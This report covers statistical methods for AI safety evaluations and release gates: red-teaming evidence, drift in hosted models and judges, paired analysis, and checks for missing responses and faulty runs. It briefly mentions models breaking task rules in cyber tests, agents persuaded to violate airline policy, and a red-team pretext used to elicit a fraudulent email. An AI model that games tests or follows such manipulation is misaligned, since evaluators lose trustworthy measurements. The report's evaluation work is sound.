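Both tasks involved labelling ordinary texts, so applying the proposal to safety evaluations is an inference. The closest equivalent is to fix the judge's prompt and then use a judge model released later. This would stop a team from searching for wording that makes the judge lenient, but the platform would also have to rescore the old model's answers with the new judge.

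A safety team can also register its plan before the model under test exists, for instance before retraining begins. This is easy to do, but it gives less protection than in Thomas's study, where the researcher has no influence over the next model. A developer that knows the test items can train the new snapshot to pass them. The team should therefore fix the plan early and keep the items sealed.

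### Why red-teaming doesn't need a plan

Red-teamers look for harmful behaviour by attacking a model in whatever way seems promising, and they change their approach when they find a weakness. They couldn't work this way if they had to write down every prompt in advance, so safety teams would be right to reject preregistration if it required that.

Showing that harm is absent takes different evidence from finding it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, call this a fundamental asymmetry. Finding a failure proves that a model isn't robust, but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove that it is.

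A red-teamer might pose as a bank's training officer and get the customer-service model to write a convincing fraudulent email. If a person confirms that the email is harmful, the finding is valid even if the red-teamer tried 300 other approaches first. The team can then plan a confirmatory run, with several hundred fresh requests in the same style, to measure how often the attack works. Exploratory results should therefore be grounds for blocking a release but never for approving one.

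Red-teamers may also want to draw a conclusion when they find no failures. Zhou and colleagues offer a method for this, again based on betting, that runs two tests side by side. The first test's hypothesis is that the model performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs, and rejecting it means the audit has found a failure. The second test's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing group, and rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit. The auditor may choose each new case based on earlier results and stop at any time. In their experiments, the tests sometimes gave a result after as few as 20 observations.

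Passing such an audit supports a broader claim of safety only if the auditor's strategy would find a failure whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove this for an auditor whose search is certain to succeed as its budget grows without limit. A human red team with two weeks before a release can't guarantee that it would find an existing failure. The team can report what it tried and that it found nothing, and the register can show how many attempts it made, but the release gate still needs a confirmatory run.

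## Outdated baselines and comparisons over time

A confirmatory run gives the new model's score, but the release gate also needs the old model's score as a baseline. The baseline is usually a score the platform stored when someone tested the old model, perhaps months earlier. If the test conditions have changed since then, the effect of that change will look like an effect of the new model.

An A/B test avoids this by running both versions at the same time. Suppose a shop gave all its customers the old checkout page in November and the new one in December. Sales would rise before Christmas whichever page was better. If the shop instead assigns customers at random to the two pages throughout December, Christmas raises sales on both, and the difference in sales between them shows the effect of the page.

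As a rough model, suppose a safety score is r + c, where r is the model's true harmful rate and c is an error that depends on the conditions at the time. Two runs in June share the same c, so it cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. With a baseline from March, the difference is

(r_new − r_old) + (c_June − c_March).

Sending more requests reduces chance error but does not change the second bracket, so a larger test can make a team more confident in a wrong answer.

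### What can change between two runs

Many teams test hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers use, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). An outside safety filter, which blocks requests or answers without altering the model, can become stricter or looser. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, can also change in this way. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which X users got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt.

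The team's own scaffold and settings also change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A team that turned reasoning off between two runs to save money could therefore mistake the effect of that setting for an effect of retraining, and one that always left it on could miss the damage from retraining.

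Other changes affect the scoring. The judge may also be a hosted model, which its provider can update, and the policy that defines harm may change. Someone may correct faulty test items or add harder ones. An update to the testing software may change how it retries failed requests or counts empty replies.

### A worsening that looks like an improvement

Suppose a team tests its models on 1,000 requests for help with fraud. In March, the judge flags 12% of the old model's responses as harmful. The judge's provider then updates it, making it more lenient. In June, the judge flags 9% of the new model's responses, and the dashboard shows a three-point improvement. But when the updated judge rescores the old model's stored responses from March, it flags only 7%.

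| Responses from | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 7% |
| New model | not scored | 9% |

The dashboard compared two scores that differ in both model and judge. The three-point fall combines a real change with a change in the judge:

9 − 12 = (9 − 7) + (7 − 12) = 2 − 5 = −3.

When the same judge scores both models, the new model is two points worse. A significance test would not have revealed the mistake, because with 1,000 requests per model the false improvement is statistically significant (95% interval −5.7 to −0.3 points). A five-point shift in a judge's results is plausible, since Zhang produced larger shifts by rewording the judge's instructions.

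Rescoring doesn't show which judge is right, so the old model's true rate may be closer to 12% than to 7%. People would have to label a sample of responses to find out. If the March judge is still available, the team should also use it to score the new model and see whether both judges agree on the direction of the change.

Using the same judge for both models removes only part of the judge's error. Kaplan argues that constant biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. But a judge that flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones reports (s − f) times the true difference. With s = 70% and f = 2%, a worsening of three points appears as about two, which could bring a model within its margin.

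### How much hosted models and judges drift

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse 398 dangerous biology requests. It retested four hosted models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refused in first run | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
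| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Gemini's improvement coincided with a change in where its refusals came from. The filter in Google's API, which is separate from the model, produced none of them in the first run and almost all of them in July. The three language models that graded the answers may also have changed, but this is unlikely to explain much, because refusals rose for one tested model, fell for two and stayed level for another. A new model that refused 60% of the requests would look worse than GPT-5.5 against the first baseline but better against the second.

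*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025 through the same API name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August figures come from an earlier run by the test's original developers, so the set-up may have differed. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that ChatGPT-5 itself had changed. A platform can add a similar check by keeping an open model on its own servers and testing it in every session.

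Drift is also common among less prominent providers. For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because their weights are published. No provider confirmed a particular change, though one said it made changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change affected safety. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had drawn attention to drift by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI had released those as separate versions.

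Updating a judge model can change its scores in different ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a specially built set, but the difference on ordinary proposals was small enough to be chance. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific explanation for each. A team therefore can't adjust its old scores by assuming that newer judges are stricter.

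### Rerunning the old snapshot

The best remedy is to rerun the old snapshot alongside the new one, with the same items, judge, filters and software. The platform should mix the two models' requests in random order, so an outage or update partway through affects both. It should also hide from the judge which model wrote each response. This roughly doubles the cost of the test, and the team has to keep the old model available.

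Rerunning the baseline alongside the new evaluation removes most kinds of drift from the comparison, but it can't reveal a fault that affects both runs, such as a judge that misses polite fraud advice. A strong outside filter can also make two very different models look equally safe. If customers might use the model without the filter, the team needs to test it with and without the filter.

If the old model is hosted, it may have worsened since its release. A replacement for GPT-5.5 that refused 55% of the biology requests would score higher than the July rerun but 12 points lower than the first run. The gate would pass the replacement even though nobody had approved that decline. The platform should therefore compare the rerun with both the new model and the responses stored at the time of approval.

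### Rescoring stored responses and anchor items

Sometimes the old model is no longer available. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics. While the test was being designed, Google changed its Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints twice and retired earlier versions. The final version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones in categories such as physical violence. The paper kept an older set of topics for this comparison because the earlier versions had been tested on it.

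A platform can use today's judge to rescore an old model's responses only if it has stored the full responses, not just their scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts one call to a strong judge at about $0.0016, so rescoring 1,000 short responses would cost less than $2. Rescoring removes the effect of a changed judge, but not the effect of anything that changed the responses themselves, such as the system prompt, the scaffold or a filter.

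Anchor items, which are fixed, human-labeled responses, can reveal when rescoring is necessary. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals, and because the responses never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li tested this on ratings of answer quality by replacing one Gemini judge with another, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 ordinary items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

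Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 anchor calls to decide how to handle a new judge. If its scores all differ from the old judge's by a similar amount, the team can adjust the old scores. If it ranks items differently, adjusting the old scores can't reproduce the new ranking, so the team has to rescore the responses. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. On a safety test, most responses may deserve the same label, so the anchors should include plenty of harmful and borderline responses. A random sample of 200 responses with a 7% harmful rate would contain only about 14 harmful ones.

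Anchors detect only drift in the judge. Their human labels can also become outdated, because people may change where they draw the line between harmful and harmless, and Li recommends refreshing the labels periodically.

### Versions and expiry dates

Recording the version of every component takes little effort and shows which comparisons are unreliable. Besides the configuration, the run register should include the model's provider, any outside filters and the testing software. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) also labels each score with the policy version in force, which matters when an organisation changes its definition of harm.

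A provider can change a model without changing its version name. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes checking the fingerprint that one judge returned with every call, which identifies the system behind the name. Where a provider returns no fingerprint, a team can't rule out a change just because the name is the same. Monitoring can detect some of these changes. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used costs about $0.14 a year per model, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of replies and was practical on 131 endpoints. Neither method measures harm, so a team that gets an alarm from either one still needs to rerun its safety test.

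A platform can also set baselines to expire. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of open chat models, concludes that a score needs to be remeasured before anyone applies it to a new release, but doesn't establish how long a score stays valid. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year in hosted models, which allows a rough estimate. If changes occur at a steady rate, a three-month-old baseline has about a 19% chance of describing a model that has since changed, or about 42% for Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate.

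It makes more sense to expire a baseline whenever a recorded component changes, and to set a maximum age to guard against silent changes. This requires more frequent reruns, and silent changes between the last check and the expiry date still go unnoticed.

### Comparing models request by request

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much precision a paired analysis adds, with formulas equivalent to

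Var(difference) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n,

where n is the number of requests, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two models' scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. A positive ρ reduces the variance.

Suppose that in the fraud example, under the June judge, 60 requests drew harmful answers from both models, 30 only from the new one and 10 only from the old one. The variances are about 0.082 for the new model and 0.065 for the old one, and ρ is about 0.74. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a standard error of √(0.147/1000), or 1.2 points, and a 95% interval from 0.4 points better to 4.4 points worse for the new model. The paired standard error is √(0.0396/1000), or 0.63 points, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points worse. Both analyses use the same answers, but only the paired one shows clearly that the new model is worse.

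When the variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal curve, like those above, can fail on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends a Bayesian paired method instead.

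Individual changes are worth reporting as well as the average. *RADE* (2026) uses the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions, which is 4% here, twice the net change. This share can reveal improvements and failures that cancel out in the average. But some outcomes would differ even if the model had not changed, so Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model to see how much of the apparent drift is noise.

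### What NIST's regression models add

A platform usually holds results for many models on overlapping sets of items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3, analyse such data with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version for a safety test would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_m + b_i,

where p is the probability that model m answers request i harmfully, a_m is the model's overall tendency to do so, and b_i is how readily the request draws harmful answers from any model. The method treats the b_i as random draws from a wider population of requests, and uses the results of all the models to estimate them.

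The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is expected performance on all similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which items happened to be in the test. A release gate usually needs generalized accuracy, since customers' requests will differ from the test items. On data from 22 AI models and three tests of ability, the regression models often estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages did.

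These statistical models also separate variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. This would let a safety team distinguish an AI model that always gives harmful answers to 5% of requests from one that gives a harmful answer to any request 5% of the time. Only the first has a specific gap that the team can look for. Estimates of item difficulty can also expose faulty items. The statistical models require extra assumptions about the data, though NIST notes that they provide some ways of checking those assumptions.

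*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a simpler linear version gives the same result as the paired test when comparing only two models. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, leaving out the term for individual questions raised the standard error of a comparison from 1.3 to 1.6 points, because it lost most of the benefit of pairing.

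In the fraud example's original comparison, no regression can separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the model, because the March judge scored only the old model and the June judge scored only the new one. Separating the two effects requires scores from both judges on some of the same responses.

### Same grading, but not always the same prompts

A team that reruns its old model to compare it with a new one must decide whether to give both the same prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, addressed this in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders, but allows the prompts and settings used to generate answers to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at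 its best.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. A prompt written for the old model may not suit the new one, so using it for both could make the new model look less capable than it is. But a team that wants to release the new model has little reason to look hard for a better prompt. The platform could require equal effort in tuning prompts for both models, or have someone outside the team do the tuning. The guidance says to tune prompts on different items from those used for the final result.

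Better prompting can also create a false alarm. If evaluators have learned new techniques since March, the new model may score higher only because they are better at bringing out its abilities. Reporting each model's results with both the old prompts and its best prompts shows how much of the rise comes from the new techniques.

The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes refusal tests, so applying it to the fraud example is an inference. The team in that example wants to know how the models respond to customers, who won't rewrite their requests to suit each model. So the requests should stay the same across models, while each model keeps the system prompt and scaffold it will have in the product.

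### Saturated tests and ageing human baselines

Even a perfectly matched comparison reveals little if the test is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the limit to be distinguished. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. Refusals of legitimate research requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6% with version 4.7. Correct refusals of potentially dangerous requests were already at 100%, so the test could not show whether the stricter model was also safer.

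A model that already gets the safest possible score can also become less safe without its score changing. If a model's harmful rate rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, a test with 200 requests will still find no harmful answers about 37% of the time. Harder items can make the test sensitive again, but they have no baseline. Before retiring the old items, the platform should run both sets on the old and new models. If the old model is no longer available, scores on the new set can only serve as a baseline for later models.

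Some tests of dangerous ability compare a model with a human baseline, such as experts, or novices who have only a search engine. These baselines become outdated as people get better tools. Results about AI assistance also become outdated. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory work related to viruses. That finding can't support a claim about a model released a year later.

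Such trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. An organisation can at least store the participants' answers, so that the current judge can grade them alongside the model's. It can also record the date, the number of participants and the tools they had. If people now have much better tools, or the model is much more capable than the models in the original trial, the gate should treat the human comparison as missing until someone repeats the trial.

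## Automated checks that a run is valid before its score is shown

Even a well-planned run with a fresh baseline produces a misleading score if part of it breaks. A login may fail, a filter may remove some answers, or the scoring code may skip answers it can't read. The fault rarely shows in the score, because the platform calculates a rate from whatever responses are left. A/B testing companies had the same problem with users who went missing from their data, so they built checks that run before anyone sees a result.

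### Sample ratio mismatch

Companies usually look for a sample ratio mismatch, an implausibly large gap between planned and observed group sizes, with a chi-square test,

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed number of users in a group, E is the expected number, and the sum covers all groups. Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page by a co-author of the Booking.com paper, gives two examples in which 1,000 users should divide evenly. A split of 502 to 498 has a p-value of 0.90, so chance easily explains it. A split of 600 to 400 gives χ² = 40, which would occur by chance about once in four billion tests. The ratio alone isn't enough, because a split of two to three means nothing with 5 users and a great deal with 5,000.

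Every A/B test at Microsoft has to pass a check for sample ratio mismatch before the platform shows its results, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. A test fails if the p-value is below 0.0005. Microsoft chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and real faults usually produce much lower values. About 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests have a mismatch. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% for triggered tests, which include only users who meet some condition, such as visiting the checkout page.

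Missing users matter because they are often the ones most affected by the change. A team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16 and expected people to use it more. Measured engagement fell instead, and the test triggered a mismatch warning. Some users had used the new carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed this, the same test showed a significant increase in engagement.

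A mismatch in group sizes can also make a worse version look better. In a test that Vermeer describes, 2.48% of 9,463 users converted (for example, by buying something) on the old page, and 2.51% of 7,681 on the new one. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, so some users probably left before the tracking software recorded them. If the 1,782 missing users all left without converting, the new page's rate was 2.04%, almost 18% lower than the old page's.

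*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues, 2019) compares a mismatch to a fever, which can have many causes. The paper sorts the causes by stage, drawing on A/B tests at four companies, and Vermeer's *Taxonomy Of Causes* adds examples. The right-hand column below suggests how each stage could go wrong in a safety run.

| Stage | Cause in an A/B test | Possible counterpart in a safety run |
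|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A bug gives one group 49.9% of users instead of 50% | A leftover cap sends one model fewer prompts |
| Execution | The new version crashes, and its records are lost | The new model's long answers hit a time limit |
| Log processing | A bot filter removes very active users | A parser discards answers in an unexpected format |
| Analysis | The analysis keeps only users who saw the new feature | The analysis keeps only answers that aren't refusals |
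| Interference | Someone pauses one version for a while | Someone cancels one model's run early |

### eBay's two monitors

eBay runs hundreds of A/B tests on any given day, and in early 2019 it began to automate these checks. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, describe two monitors.

One monitor checks the random assignment. eBay's software sorts users into 100 buckets that should all be the same size, and the monitor calculates a population stability index,

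PSI = Σ (p − 0.01) ln(p / 0.01),

where p is the share of users in a bucket and the sum covers all 100. The index is zero if the buckets are equal. Nie and colleagues tried it on 291 sets of real data without a fault and 33 to which they had added extra users. It found 32 of the 33 faults and raised no false alarms, whereas an ordinary chi-square test found all 33 but raised 30 false alarms. The new formula probably deserves little of the credit. When deviations are small, the index is almost the same as χ² divided by the number of users, and in this comparison its cut-off was about twice as high as the chi-square test's would be at the same significance level.

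The other monitor compares the sizes of the two groups while an experiment is running. eBay's earlier version used a t-test, which flagged gaps as small as 0.1% when an experiment had millions of users. The current version looks for evidence that a group's share is off by at least 1 percentage point (for an even split), and it uses a sequential test so that repeated checks don't add false alerts. On data from 519 experiments, false alerts fell from 719 to 16 while correct ones stayed at about 280, so the share of alerts that were correct rose from 28% to 95%.

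Both versions found only about 48% of the cases labelled as faulty. Nie and colleagues had labelled every gap above 1% as a fault without investigating it, so some of the missed cases in small samples were probably due to chance. Their labels and new monitor also ignore very small gaps, so part of the improvement came from how the comparison was set up.

In one case the monitor detected a filtering problem that was the reverse of MSN's. A new version slowed down eBay's site in one country. Bots there took longer to click through pages, so the bot filter misclassified them as people and left them in the data. The groups in that country differed by about 11%.

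### A/A tests

Both groups in an A/A test get the same version, so any systematic difference must come from the testing system. Vermeer recommends checking A/A tests after a mismatch, because if they also have one, the cause probably affects many experiments.

A safety platform can do the same by submitting one snapshot twice, under two names, and comparing the runs as if they came from an old and a new model. Both runs should lose about the same number of responses. If the platform tests for regressions at the 5% level, about 5 in 100 such comparisons should flag one. Twelve or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time and would suggest that the platform underestimates the noise in its scores.

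Too few alarms are also a bad sign, because they may mean that the platform isn't using a paired analysis and so could miss real regressions. Engineers need to turn off any caching of answers, since the second set would otherwise be a copy of the first and always agree with it.

A/A tests can't detect a fault that affects only one model, such as a parser that fails on the new model's answer format, or a fault that affects every model equally. For example, a judge that labels every response harmless passes all A/A tests. Detecting that fault requires a positive control, which is a model known to misbehave.

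### Missing responses in a safety run

In a safety run, the equivalent of missing users is losing more scored responses from one model than from another. Suppose a team sends the same 1,000 prompts to its old model and its new one.

| | Scored | Missing | Harmful | Harmful rate among scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 994 | 6 | 30 | 3.0% |
| New model | 968 | 32 | 20 | 2.1% |

The new model looks safer, and it would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points.

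The platform should test whether the share of missing responses differs between the models, 6 in 1,000 against 32 in 1,000. This gives χ² of about 18 and a p-value of about 0.00002, well below Microsoft's threshold. The A/B test's check would miss this difference, because comparing 994 and 968 with an even split gives a p-value of about 0.56. That check assumes the number of users in each group varies by chance, but the platform sent exactly 1,000 prompts to each model.

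The next step is to find out how much the missing responses could change the result. Vermeer describes a method called extreme value bounds, which recalculates the result under the best and worst assumptions about the missing data. If all 32 missing responses were harmless, the new model's rate would be 2.0%. If all were harmful, it would be 52 in 1,000, or 5.2%. The old model's rate would be between 3.0% and 3.6%. So the new model could be from 1.6 percentage points better to 2.2 percentage points worse, even before allowing for chance. Ten harmful responses among the 32 would be enough to cancel the apparent improvement.

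Vermeer warns that in A/B tests these bounds are often too wide to be useful, and analysts also have to guess how many users are missing. A safety platform, however, can identify exactly which prompts have no score and can usually resend them.

The worst case is extreme, but harmful responses may well be more likely to go missing than harmless ones. Detailed instructions take longer to write than a refusal, so they are more likely to hit a time limit. A provider's filter may block dangerous text, and a judge model may refuse to label it. If customers will use the model with the same filter, a blocked response is harmless. Otherwise, the team doesn't know what customers would receive and should treat the response as missing.

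A run can pass the significance test for unequal losses even though its missing responses could change the gate's verdict. If the old model loses none of 200 responses and the new one loses 6, the p-value is well above 0.0005, yet those 6 responses could raise the new model's rate by 3 points. If both models lose 50 of 1,000 responses, the losses are equal, but either rate could be up to 5 points too low. The platform should therefore recalculate the verdict with every missing response from the new model counted as harmful and every one from the old model as harmless, and withhold the score if the verdict changes. The significance test is still useful because it can detect a fault in the run that may also have damaged some of the scored responses.

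### Finding where the responses went

Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, recommend recording every stage that users pass through in an experiment and checking for a mismatch at several of them. At an online shop, for example, some users might fail to download the new version, and others might never reach the page where it appears. A safety platform could keep similar counts for its prompts. In the invented example, they might look like this:

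| Stage | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Response received | 998 | 975 |
| Response readable | 996 | 971 |
| Label from the judge | 994 | 968 |

Most of the new model's missing responses are lost before they reach the platform, which suggests a time limit or a filter is the cause. Microsoft also breaks mismatches down by segment, such as browser type, because many faults affect only one segment. A safety platform can do the same by type of harm, language and prompt length. If all 32 missing responses came from a set of 100 prompts about weapons, the worst-case rate for weapons would be at least 32%, although the worst-case average would still be 5.2%.

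Suppose time limits turn out to be the cause. The team raises the limit and resends the missing prompts to both models. The new model gives 32 responses, 14 of them harmful, and the old model gives 6, none of them harmful. The final rates are 3.0% for the old model and 3.4% for the new one. The new model had appeared to be an improvement but now scores slightly worse, by a margin that could be due to chance.

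A time limit that counts time spent waiting for a busy service might cut off more responses from whichever model the team tested at a busy hour. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, offers a "working limit" that, according to its documentation, excludes this waiting time.

Inspect also lets a team decide how many errors to tolerate. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, a run continues unless more than 10% of its samples fail. Failed samples get no score, and the user sees a warning. A 10% limit is too lenient for a safety test where harmful responses are rare, though it may suit a test of coding ability. If 100 of 1,000 responses were missing and 19 of the other 900 were harmful, the displayed rate would be 2.1%, but the true rate could be as high as 11.9%.

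### Refusals are not missing responses

A refusal is the right response on many safety tests, but some tools can count it as an error. The UK AI Security Institute describes an Inspect setting that does this. The setting may be useful in a test of ability, where a refusal hides what the model can do. On a fraud test, it would remove refusals from the score if the run were also set to continue after errors.

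Suppose the old model refuses 180 of 200 fraud requests and answers 10 of the other 20 harmfully. The new model refuses 150 and answers 20 of the other 50 harmfully. Excluding refusals makes the harmful rate appear to fall from 50% to 40%, even though the share of all requests answered harmfully doubles from 5% to 10%.

A team shouldn't use refusals to decide which responses to count, because retraining can affect how often a model refuses. Counting responses this way is the same mistake as choosing a bad condition in a triggered A/B test. Microsoft advises testers to select users by a condition that describes their experience before the change, so that the change can't affect who is counted.

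### Reading the logs

Counting responses can't identify those that were scored for the wrong reason. For example, an AI agent that fails to break into a test server because its tools never started gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need to examine the agent's instructions, its actions and the grading as well as the final result.

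One proposal for analysing agent logs sets out four principles. Evaluators should first decide what the analysis has to establish. If they are looking for rare dangerous actions, they should tolerate false alarms, since people can check the few cases found. The logs must also be complete, because a reviewer who can't see an agent's instructions can't judge whether it broke the rules. Next, evaluators should write a rubric with precise conditions for each label and test it against human labels on logs they didn't use to write it. Finally, they should compare the labels with each run's outcome. If agents take a shortcut only in runs that fail anyway, the shortcut hasn't inflated the score.

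Kirgis and colleagues applied this approach to τ-bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the share of tasks that an average model completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

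The same kind of fault in a test of dangerous ability would make a model look much less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. The computing set-up can also lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding test between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

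The automated rubric used on τ-bench examined only failed runs, so it could find faults that lowered scores but not faults that raised them. Failed runs are the right ones to examine in a test of dangerous ability, because failure is the reassuring result. In a test of harmful answers, the reassuring result is a response labelled harmless, so those responses are the ones to reread. The team in the fraud example at the start of the report instead reread only the responses that the judge had flagged.

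Logs can also show differences in behaviour that the score doesn't reflect. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on τ-bench, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe spending about $1,000 testing models with a scaffold from τ-bench's official repository before an automated log analysis showed that the scaffold's worked examples included items from the test itself. They discarded all the results from that scaffold. On a safety test, a similar leak could show a model how to refuse the requests it is about to face. A platform can catch exact copies with a simple search of the scaffold's text for test items before the run.

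Kapoor and colleagues also warn about agents that fail silently when a provider limits their requests. The testing software then records a wrong answer, although the model never had a proper chance to respond.

Models may cheat as well. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had broken the rules of the task in some of its cyber tests.

### Checking validity before quality

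In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether runs were valid before scoring the answers. They tested an agent that answers business questions from a company's database, using 50 questions, two model configurations and three repetitions, for 300 runs in all. They looked for crashes, failed logins and early refusals, and checked whether the answers contained real data. The Fast configuration failed this check, giving up early in 73% of its runs and returning real data in only 21%. The Reasoning configuration never gave up early and returned real data in 73%.

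Fast nevertheless looked better on one measure of risk, giving implausible numbers in 3 of 150 runs, compared with 16 of 150 for Reasoning. But if all of those came from answers with real data, the rates among such answers were about 10% for Fast and 15% for Reasoning. Most of the difference would then be due to Fast answering so little, as with Anthropic's models on the BBQ bias test.

Kolli and colleagues report quality scores for Fast, although their framework calls for discarding or rerunning an invalid batch before interpreting its quality. A platform could prevent this by withholding scores for invalid batches. It would still need a different rule for refusals, because they can indicate a broken set-up in a data tool but are often correct on a safety test.

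Their treatment of undecided cases is easier to reuse. A scorer can return "unknown", and the evaluation excludes those cases from the pass rate and reports how many there were. A safety dashboard could show "2.1% harmful, 968 of 1,000 scored" instead of only "2.1%".

### When to void a run

Some runs are too faulty to count. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a simulated company where language models play the colleagues. Each task has a script of events, such as a colleague sending a certain message at a certain time. After the run, software checks whether these events took place as written. If they didn't, the run is void, because the agent never faced the intended situation.

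A judge then marks each requirement as passed, failed or undecidable, and a run with an undecidable requirement gets no score. When the agent didn't cause the fault, the software repeats the run, up to three tries in all. Of 6,000 runs, 53 never received a grade.

When a test measures whether an agent leaks a password, a safety platform could void the run if the password never appeared in the agent's files. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't have leaked the password would count as safe.

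A team could use voiding to discard runs it doesn't like, so the platform should apply the rule automatically, before anyone sees the score, and keep void runs in the register. It should also compare how often each model's runs are void. In CoworkerBench, most reruns were needed because the judge had returned no grade. If a judge fails more often on long transcripts, the rule may remove more runs from a model that takes more actions, much as the bot filter removed MSN's most active users.

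### Errors made by automated log readers

People can't read every log on a busy platform, so language models will have to read most of them. Kirgis and colleagues compared two models' reviews of the 50 τ-bench tasks with their own manual review. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the faulty ones. The manual review followed an initial automated pass, which may have made the models' results look better than they were.

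False alarms would be a bigger problem on a platform where faults are rare. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks (48%). If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 46 faulty runs and 456 sound ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Its error rate on ordinary logs may well be lower, since it saw only failed runs here. A platform would have to measure that rate before letting a log reader block scores.

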